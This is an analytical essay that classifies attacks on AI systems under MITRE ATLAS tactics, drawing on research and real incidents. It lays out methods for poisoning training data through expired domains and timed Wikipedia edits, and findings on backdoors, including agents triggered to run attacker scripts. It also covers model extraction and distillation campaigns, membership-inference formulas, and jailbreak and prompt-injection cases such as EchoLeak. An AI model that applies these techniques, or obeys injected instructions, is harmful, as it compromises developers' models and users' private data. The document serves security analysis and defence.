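| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
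| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even a new one can have some. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

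To find out whether this was enough, the researchers simulated a targeted attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They couldn't have changed the captions in a real attack, so they looked for pictures that already had useful captions and whose domains cost no more than $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model then misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture as unsuitable for work, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

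An attacker who buys an expired domain can reach only people who download the dataset after the purchase. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of real attacks in CC-3M and LAION-400M and found none. Six of the ten datasets later adopted cryptographic hashes, which let a user check that a picture hasn't changed. But the check also fails when a picture's owner has merely resized it.

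An attacker needs a different method for Wikipedia, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Language-model developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. Making one takes nearly a day, and the software copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore predict to the minute when it will reach an article, and edit the article just before then. The edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

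Most text used to train language models comes from elsewhere on the web, and developers filter it heavily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who post in the public discussion areas of other people's websites. The paper introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating how much of this material survives crawling and filtering, and concludes that such posts are a possible route into training data. The attacker doesn't need to buy a domain or time an edit, but is less certain that the text will end up in the dataset.

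### About 250 documents

Researchers experimenting on language models used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who has to poison a fixed percentage must plant more of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. Their study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs that many.

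The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. In each of these eight settings, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

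As Anthropic describes it, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

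One hundred documents weren't enough to backdoor any model, but 250 were enough at every size, with increases of more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the smallest model was the last to show the backdoor and had the smallest increase, about 240, while the others ended between roughly 400 and 520. If the percentage mattered most, the smallest model would have been the easiest to poison.

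Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

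During training, a model processes examples in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suggest that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. The spam-filter example is similar, in that each email changes the weight separately.

The finding that 250 web pages can plant a backdoor may not hold for other behaviours or for commercial models. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, the largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the pretraining experiments didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic also argues that getting material into the training data is harder for attackers than writing enough of it, since an attacker who is sure of getting one page in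 can make that page longer.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models further, using only clean data, to act as agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, where the attacker could replace the script at any time without changing the model.

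One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on some computers. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command:

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
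| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts may make the attack look more reliable than it is on a single attempt, because a rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is compatible with an average as low as 8% per attempt. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by saying that an attacker gets many attempts across many users and needs only one success. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

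These results came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger were much less effective, and with the file-path trigger they gave the largest model a rate of only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a belief about how a system works. The prose is also harder for developers to filter out, because it has no telltale conversation format.

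The researchers then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the training data, the command still appeared for 1.4% of prompts. This is weak evidence because it comes from one training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison had a lower rate, 0.8%. Still, the results suggest that this kind of backdoor needs far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

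The backdoor hardly showed straight after pretraining. It emerged when the researchers trained the models on clean examples of how to act as an agent, a step that a developer might hope would remove it. In the largest model, the success rate with the file-path trigger then reached 92.0%.

### Six ATLAS entries for one backdoor

Suppose the attacker with the "zorvane" emails publishes them in a free dataset, and the email provider downloads it. MITRE spreads the resulting attack over five tactics:

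| What happens | ATLAS entry | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker puts the dataset online | Publishing poisoned artefacts | Resource Development |
| The provider takes the dataset into its system | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Initial Access |
| The training set now contains the attacker's emails | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence |
| The provider trains a filter with the backdoor | Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging and Persistence |
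| The attacker adds "zorvane" to a scam | Insert Backdoor Trigger | AI Attack Staging |
| The dataset becomes less useful and people stop trusting it | Erode Dataset Integrity | Impact |

AI Attack Staging appears twice, once when the provider trains the filter and again, perhaps months later, when the attacker writes the scam. If the attacker had no access to the filter in between, AI Model Access begins only when the scam reaches the filter.

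MITRE has changed where it places Training Data Poisoning. In January 2024, the security company Wiz listed the technique under Resource Development and Persistence, and PromptRiskDB lists it under the same two tactics. Neither lists it under AI Attack Staging. Both listings predate the current entry text, which MITRE last modified on 31 July 2026. MITRE probably dropped Resource Development in that revision. The technique was also renamed at some point, and MITRE D3FEND still uses the older title, *Poison Training Data*, and the older wording.

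Resource Development suited an attacker who prepares data before choosing a victim. MITRE still covers part of that work under this tactic, as the publication of poisoned artefacts. PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* records an older Resource Development entry that covered only datasets, and its identifier does not appear in the July 2026 data. Someone who posts poisoned text in a discussion thread, with no particular developer in mind, is preparing a resource in much the same way, but MITRE now lists Training Data Poisoning only under Persistence.

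The argument for Persistence is that the effect outlasts the data, as MITRE points out in the new entry. The deployed filter keeps its backdoor even if the email provider deletes the poisoned dataset and changes every password. If the provider deletes the filter but keeps the dataset, the next training run recreates the backdoor. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained come closest to the usual meaning of persistence, because an attacker could use the same backdoor repeatedly to run new scripts.

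However, MITRE defines Persistence as maintaining a foothold, and an attacker who has only posted something online doesn't have one. A backdoor may later give them their first access to the victim's system, but if they only wanted to make the model worse, they may never get access. Poisoning also isn't always permanent. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

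AI Attack Staging could also include poisoning of training data, since its definition gives poisoning the target model as an example. One of its techniques, Poison AI Model, already covers training on poisoned data. That placement makes sense when the attacker does the training, for instance by fine-tuning a public model on poisoned data and uploading the result, but less sense when the victim does. Staging means using knowledge of the target and access to it to tailor an attack, but Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's architecture, the rest of the data or the later training. The model didn't exist yet when the attacker wrote the documents. Leaving Training Data Poisoning out of AI Attack Staging therefore fits the definition, although the definition's example suggests otherwise.

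None of these tactics properly describes the developer's part. The attacker's documents have no effect on a model until the developer trains on them, and the attacker can't make that happen or see when it does. ATLAS has a technique for attacks that rely on a victim's action, User Execution, but MITRE's examples involve loading and running malicious files and models. An analyst would have to interpret the technique broadly to include a training run. Recording that run as a separate step would show when the harmful documents affected the model.

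The attacker can also skip the last staging step, Insert Backdoor Trigger. MITRE describes it as something the attacker does to an input, and applies it only to predictive AI. With the file-path trigger, the user supplies the trigger by making an ordinary request, so the attacker has nothing left to do.

### VirusTotal and Tay

Poisoning proceeded differently in two real incidents among the ATLAS case studies. The first involved VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to check. Security companies use the collected files as training data. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual number of samples from one ransomware family. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one sample into many variants, and had uploaded them within a short time. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several companies'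 products began to classify them as that ransomware.

An analyst could record this as Resource Development for getting the tool, AI Attack Staging for making the variants, Initial Access for the route through VirusTotal, and Persistence for the poisoned data. The attacker did the staging before Initial Access and didn't need to query any company's model. Nobody has established what the attacker wanted, and the poisoning could have affected any company that trained on the files. It is hard to prove that poisoned data changed a particular model, which may be why MITRE rates Training Data Poisoning as Realized, meaning that an attacker has used it in a real incident, but Poison AI Model only as Demonstrated.

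Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, and it began to produce similar ones. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some users had exploited a "repeat after me" feature, so part of the offensive output was repetition and not the result of training.

The users who attacked Tay started with AI Model Access, by talking to a finished product. Each message was both a query and a possible training example, so they could see from Tay's replies whether the attack was working and adjust their next messages. They needed no proxy, trigger or separate staging step, and the harm followed within hours. Persistence describes this attack poorly because the users had no lasting hold on Tay and the effect ended when Microsoft switched it off. Persistence fits the VirusTotal case better because the altered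 files could stay in a company's training data and affect each new model trained on them.

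## When is querying a model already the theft?

Some attackers take information out of a model using the same kind of queries that paying customers send. The best-known attack of this type is model extraction. ATLAS lists it as Train Proxy via Replication under AI Attack Staging, and as Extract AI Model under Exfiltration, the tactic for stealing data from a victim.

The two entries share two sentences almost word for word. Both describe training a copy offline on the target's answers to repeated queries.

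| | Train Proxy via Replication | Extract AI Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | AI Attack Staging | Exfiltration |
| Parent technique | Create Proxy AI Model | Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| Purpose | Crafting adversarial data, to evade the target or flood it with false detections | Avoiding the price of each query, stealing intellectual property |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | Realized |

The two entries differ only in the attacker's purpose, and MITRE also recommends some of the same defences for both, such as limiting queries and making outputs less precise.

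### One log, two entries

Suppose a company sells an image filter to websites. A customer sends a picture, and the filter answers "allowed" or "banned" with a probability. On 2 March, one account sends 40,000 pictures, one per second:

| Time | Account | Picture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:01 | 4471 | Swimmers on a beach | Allowed, 0.97 |
| 09:00:02 | 4471 | Kitchen knife | Allowed, 0.81 |
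| 09:00:03 | 4471 | Man holding a rifle | Banned, 0.92 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20:06:40 | 4471 | Toy pistol | Banned, 0.58 |

The account then stops sending queries. In April, a rival might start selling a cheaper filter trained on those answers, which would make the queries Extract AI Model. Or someone might use a copy of the filter to alter a violent picture until it passes, then post the picture on a customer's website, which would make the queries Train Proxy via Replication. The same person could do both. The account might also belong to a photo agency that was sorting its archive and never trained anything. The log is identical in every case, so on 2 March the company can tell that someone has enough answers to train a copy, but not which entry, if any, applies.

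The images sent to a model sometimes suggest that someone is copying it. Papernot and colleagues' method for training a proxy produces near-duplicates in which every pixel's value has changed by a fixed amount, and few ordinary customers would send those. But a thief could use the same method to make fewer queries, so even this pattern would suggest copying without revealing its purpose.

### Accuracy and fidelity

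The purpose does affect what kind of copy the attacker wants. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two measures of success. If f is the target, f̂ the copy and y the correct answer for an input x, then

accuracy = the probability that f̂(x) = y

fidelity = the probability that f̂(x) = f(x)

Suppose the image filter classifies 90 out of 100 test pictures correctly. One copy gets 95 right, because it corrects seven of the filter's ten mistakes and makes two new ones. It agrees with the filter on 91 pictures. Another copy agrees with the filter on 99 pictures and differs only on one that the filter got right, so it gets 89 right.

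A rival who wants to sell a filter would prefer the copy with 95% accuracy, while an attacker looking for banned pictures that the filter allows would prefer the one with 99% fidelity, because that copy has kept all the filter's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues similarly associate accuracy with theft and fidelity with reconnaissance for further attacks. They also define a stricter goal, functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same answer as the target on every possible input. Carlini and colleagues achieved this for only one part of a language model, its last layer.

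The defender can't use these measures to choose between the ATLAS entries in time. The company can't measure a copy it doesn't have, and attackers don't always need the kind of copy that would suit them best. Papernot and colleagues' proxies were poor classifiers but still produced effective adversarial examples. The measures become more useful once a rival product is on sale. If it makes the same odd mistakes as the original, that is some evidence of copying, although a thief who also trained on correct labels may have removed many of those mistakes.

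### Two aims, one procedure

MITRE can defend the split because a tactic describes why an attacker does something. An attacker who copies a model to prepare an evasion is still preparing, while one who wants the copy itself commits the theft by making it. The distinction also matters to the victim, because a company that expects evasion can retrain its filter so that attacks made on the old copy work less well, but retraining doesn't take a copy back from a rival.

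This is a good reason to have two tactics, but not necessarily two techniques. ATLAS can list one technique under several tactics. Manipulate AI Model, for example, appears under both AI Attack Staging and Persistence. MITRE could have treated extraction the same way. An analyst who knew that someone had copied a model, but not why, could then record the technique without choosing a tactic.

ATLAS may list extraction twice because each sub-technique belongs to one parent, and extraction fits under two. Create Proxy AI Model covers every source of a stand-in model, including a public download, while Exfiltration via AI Inference API covers everything an attacker can learn through queries, including facts about the training data. The two entries have separate maturity ratings, so the same procedure is rated "used in a real incident" under one name and only "demonstrated" under the other.

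### The campaigns against Claude

The most detailed real incident that ATLAS records under Extract AI Model is a group of campaigns against Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic calls the method generally legitimate and says developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected that these companies had violated its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

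| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Evidence particular to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
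| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models and are unrelated to proxy models. Anthropic found one service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

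In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, which would produce examples for training another model to reason. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

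A larger accusation followed in June. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote to US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign focused on software engineering and agentic reasoning, and that Alibaba had no comment.

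### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution of the three earlier campaigns. It cited matching IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check this evidence because Anthropic's post doesn't include account records or IP addresses. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and The Next Web pointed out that cheap imitations are a material risk for a company preparing to sell shares.

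Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on the subject. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory named Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies from Anthropic's February post, and listed the models each had targeted. The agencies said only that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns.

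A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The companies' gains are harder to measure. The advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, and Anthropic also attributes a significant part of the companies' progress to American models. But a count of exchanges measures what the companies collected, not how much their models improved. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting and countering distillation.

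### A theft without a staging step

MITRE records the three earlier campaigns as a case study with seven steps:

| Step | What the companies did, or what might follow | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used commercial proxy services to get around the ban | Resource Development |
| 2 | Generated large sets of prompts | Resource Development |
| 3 | Reached Claude's API through about 24,000 accounts | AI Model Access |
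| 4 | Queried Claude repeatedly and trained their own models on the answers | Exfiltration |
| 5 | Acquired Claude's capabilities at a fraction of the development cost | Impact |
| 6 | Others could use the new models for cyberattacks or disinformation | Impact |
| 7 | Users of the new models could meet harmful outputs | Impact |

MITRE leaves out AI Attack Staging, although the fourth step includes training a model offline on the target's answers, which is what Train Proxy via Replication describes. The omission follows from the rule about aims, because Anthropic accused the companies of building rival products rather than preparing an attack on Claude.

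But choosing between theft and staging depends on knowing who sent the queries. Anthropic explains that a single prompt may look harmless, and that a pattern becomes clear only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The pattern shows that someone is probably collecting training data. If Anthropic had found it without identifying the companies, an analyst would have had much less reason to choose theft over staging. One actor can also have both aims. The Next Web reports that the September advisory also accuses MiniMax of attempting prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input) against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Next Web doesn't say whether MiniMax used a distilled model to prepare the attempt.

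The third and fourth steps describe the same 16 million exchanges. Each query used the companies' access, and each answer carried some of what they wanted out of Anthropic's systems. MITRE's definition of Exfiltration describes a different kind of theft, in which an intruder moves stolen data out of a network over a hidden channel. Another case study is closer to that definition. Researchers at the security firm Skyld recovered model files from the Google Photos app, in some cases by intercepting them as the app decrypted them. Once they had a model's file, they had the complete model. Anthropic sent its answers out deliberately, thousands of times an hour, and no single answer completed the theft. Banning the accounts could stop further answers but not recover those already sent.

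The companies also did not necessarily make the "functional copy" of Claude that the entry for Extract AI Model describes. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats distillation attacks and model extraction as the same thing, which is nearly right when a model is trained directly on Claude's responses. But Anthropic says that some campaigns instead collected tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which would provide those scores. A model trained this way can improve by using Claude's judgement without learning to write like Claude. In the terms of Jagielski and colleagues, the companies wanted accuracy on valuable tasks and did not much need fidelity.

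### Membership inference

The other two techniques that MITRE lists under Exfiltration via AI Inference API reveal information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a person's medical scan, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained the model only on scans of cancer patients, the answer could reveal the person's diagnosis.

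A simple attack checks whether the model is unusually confident about the record. But some records are easy, and any good model will be confident about them whether or not it has seen them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deal with this by asking how confident models usually are about that particular record. Their likelihood-ratio attack works as follows:

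1. Gather data similar to the target's training data.
2. Train many shadow models on it, half with the record and half without.
3. Ask each shadow model about the record, note the probability p it gives the correct answer, and convert it to log-odds: φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ for the models trained with the record ("in") and for those trained without it ("out").
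5. Ask the target about the record and see which group its φ fits better:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

N is the height of the normal curve with that mean and variance. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the target assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct answer for a scan, so φ is 4.6. The shadow models trained on the scan have an average φ of 5, the others have an average of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Then Λ is about 27, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy scan with averages of 4.8 and 4.5, the same φ gives a Λ of about 0.99, which is almost no evidence either way.

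The attacker can use the same set of shadow models for every record by training each model on a random half of the data, so that each record is in the training data of about half of them. Carlini and colleagues also describe a version that needs less compute. It uses only models trained without the record and tests whether the target model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. The attacker can train all of these models before choosing a record.

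### Why false positives matter

Researchers often used to score these attacks by their average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues argue that they should instead report how many members an attack finds while making very few false accusations. Suppose an attacker has scans from a million people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, and can choose between two attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
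| Share of members it identifies | 50% | 5% |
| Share of non-members it wrongly flags | 10% | 0.001% |
| Average of the accuracy on each group | 70% | 52.5% |
| Members flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Non-members flagged | 99,900 | about 10 |
| Share of flagged people who are members | 0.5% | about 83% |

Attack B's average accuracy is barely better than a coin toss, but most of the people it flags are in the training data, while almost none of the people Attack A flags are. Carlini and colleagues found that their own attack was about ten times as powerful as earlier ones at low false-positive rates.

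### Tests on language models

Membership inference has worked less well on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested several attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that, in most settings, the attacks barely beat guessing. The paper gives two reasons for this. The models train on a huge amount of text but only a few times on each passage, and so much text overlaps that the line between members and non-members is blurred. The paper also attributes some earlier successes to flawed tests. If the members are older articles and the non-members are newer ones, an attack can score well by recognizing the date.

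These attacks used little compute and didn't use large sets of shadow models, so a stronger attack might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They applied the likelihood-ratio attack to language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training the shadow models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text.

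The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. Retraining a model with different random choices could also reverse many of the attack's decisions about individual texts, and many were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. An attacker could therefore do somewhat better than chance over many texts and still have little reason to trust the result for any one of them.

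Hayes and colleagues used models that are small by commercial standards, so their results may not carry over exactly to larger ones. But training many shadow models the size of a leading commercial model would cost an attacker far more. Membership inference is probably a more serious threat to smaller models trained repeatedly on sensitive records, such as medical classifiers.

### Model inversion

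Membership inference starts with a record, while model inversion tries to reconstruct one. Suppose a face-recognition model returns a score for each employee of a company. The attacker starts with a blank picture and changes its pixels to raise one employee's score:

maximize over x: f_k(x)

Here f_k(x) is the score for employee k. The search resembles the one for an adversarial example, except that the picture doesn't have to stay close to an original. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recovered recognizable faces this way from people's names and access to the model.

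The result shows what the model associates with a label, which is not necessarily a picture from its training data. If the label stands for one person, the result may be close to that person's face, but if it stands for all dogs, the attacker may get only a blurred, generic dog.

### The preparation behind one query

MITRE files membership inference and model inversion under Exfiltration alone. For inversion through an API, this is much like filing model extraction there, because in both cases the attacker builds up the stolen information over many queries. In the likelihood-ratio attack, a form of membership inference, almost all the work comes before the theft. The attacker may train hundreds of shadow models, and then needs only one query to the target for each record. Exfiltration covers that query but not the training of the shadow models, which fits the definition of AI Attack Staging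 well.

MITRE's entry for membership inference mentions shadow models and says that attackers could obtain them through Train Proxy via Replication. That technique fits attacks that use the target's answers to produce training data for the shadow models. It fits the likelihood-ratio attack less well, because the attacker has to know whether each shadow model learned from the record, and labels from a target that may have trained on the record could make the comparison less clear. Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts, in which the attacker trains on similar data from elsewhere, fits better. An analyst could add it to a case study as a separate staging step, but someone who read only the Exfiltration column might assume that the attack consists only of querying the victim.

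MITRE rates both techniques Feasible, meaning they have worked only in research. For membership inference, the rating may partly reflect how little a victim could notice. The attacker trains the shadow models elsewhere, and the final query can be an ordinary scan sent to a medical service.

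## How do the tactics handle attacks on and with generative models?

The older techniques in AI Attack Staging date from 2021, when most research on attacking models dealt with classifiers and detectors. Generative models, which write text or make pictures, have since become common targets, and attackers also use them as tools. MITRE labels techniques with the kinds of system they apply to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI (models that act through software tools) and enterprise (ordinary company systems). Craft Adversarial Data and its five sub-techniques are labeled only as predictive, so an analyst has to record attacks on generative models under other entries.

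### Where prompts go

A prompt is the input that a person or program gives a generative model. MITRE spreads attacks that use prompts over four tactics:

| Entry | What the attacker does | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Crafting | Writes a prompt designed to get past a system's defences | Resource Development |
| LLM Prompt Injection | Gets the model to follow the prompt, either by typing it in or by planting it in something the model will read | Execution |
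| LLM Jailbreak | Makes the model ignore its safety rules | Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation |

MITRE lists jailbreaks under two tactics because they serve two purposes. An attacker may jailbreak a model to obtain information or content it would normally withhold, which is Defense Evasion, or to make it use tools on the attacker's behalf, which is Privilege Escalation. Prompt injection fits Execution by analogy, because the model carries out the planted instructions much as a computer runs malicious code.

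The placement of Prompt Crafting is harder to justify. MITRE describes attackers who use their knowledge of the target system to write a prompt, then revise it until it works consistently. This is very close to the definition of AI Attack Staging, which also involves tailoring an attack to a target. Verify Attack, a staging technique, applies to generative models, so testing a prompt can count as staging even though writing it doesn't.

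MITRE records EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in twelve steps, none of which is AI Model Access or AI Attack Staging. Researchers at Aim Security wrote an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email, followed the instructions and leaked private data, although the recipient had never opened the email. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. The researchers had tailored the email to Copilot and designed it to get past a Microsoft classifier that looks for prompt injections. A classifier is predictive AI, so designing the email to evade it would fit Craft Adversarial Data even with that technique's current label.

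An attacker can write prompts before any contact with the target and reuse them like tools, which is one reason to put them in Resource Development. MITRE notes that people often publish jailbreak prompts that work on various models. But adversarial pictures, like the ones Li and colleagues published, are just as portable.

Attackers also don't always write the prompt first. In another exercise, researchers at the security firm Check Point used Grok and Copilot to relay messages between malware and its operator. MITRE lists accessing the assistants as the fourth step and writing the prompts as the fifth, but still puts writing the prompts under Resource Development.

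### Optimized text

MITRE's entries don't explain why Craft Adversarial Data covers only predictive AI. One possible reason is that the technique is about modified inputs. A person can compare an altered picture with the original and see that it still shows a cat, but a prompt usually has no original. Many jailbreaks also don't require gradients, because the attacker invents a story or a role that makes a forbidden request seem acceptable.

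MITRE's jailbreak entry also describes attacks in which an algorithm searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, even if the string is nonsense to a person. The entry mentions both white-box and black-box optimization, and cites *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* for attacks of this kind. An attacker can optimize text on an open model and then use it against a closed one.

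This has the same structure as evading a classifier with a proxy. If the target is a malware detector, ATLAS lists this as Black-Box Transfer, under AI Attack Staging. If the target is a chatbot, ATLAS classifies the optimization either as Prompt Crafting, under Resource Development, or as part of a jailbreak, under Defense Evasion or Privilege Escalation.

The jailbreak entry also overlaps with the staging column because it includes jailbreaking a model by changing its weights, which falls under the staging technique Manipulate AI Model. An analyst can therefore record a jailbreak as staging if it was made by changing the model's weights, but not if it was made by optimizing the model's input.

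### Which entry fits an optimized picture?

Pictures are a harder case for the predictive-only limit, because an altered picture does have an original. The pictures that got GPT-4o past price limits in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* and the screenshots that caused wrong clicks in *MissClick* contained small changes to pixels instead of written instructions. At least five ATLAS entries come close to describing such attacks:

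| Entry | Tactic | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft Adversarial Data | AI Attack Staging | The attacker alters an input so that it has the effect they want | The label excludes generative and agentic AI |
| LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development | The attacker prepares an input for a generative system | The entry is about prompts that contain instructions |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Execution | The model takes in media from an outside source and acts in unintended ways | It covers the delivery of the picture, not the optimization |
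| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Defense Evasion | It includes malicious content hidden in an image's pixels | The hidden content is an instruction |
| AI Agent Clickbait | Execution | It includes visual cues that make an agent click the wrong button | The entry is about deceptive web content, not slight changes to pixels |

Craft Adversarial Data best describes how the attacker makes the picture, and indirect prompt injection describes how it reaches the model. An analyst could record the attack reasonably well by using both, but would have to ignore the label on Craft Adversarial Data.

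The label is also hard to apply to models like these. The models in *MissClick* return the coordinates of a click, which is as much a prediction as a classifier's output, but they are parts of AI agents. Many multimodal models also use an image encoder, which doesn't generate anything. Optimizing an image against the encoder attacks a component that works much like a classifier, even though the product built around it is generative.

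Other ATLAS entries apply the idea of adversarial data to generative models. Erode AI Model Integrity covers attackers who degrade a model with "adversarial data inputs", and has the generative and agentic labels. Under the Impact tactic, Resource-Intensive Queries describes "sponge examples", inputs that increase the energy use and response time of vision and language models. Craft Adversarial Data, the technique for making such inputs, lists maximum energy consumption as a possible effect but excludes language models.

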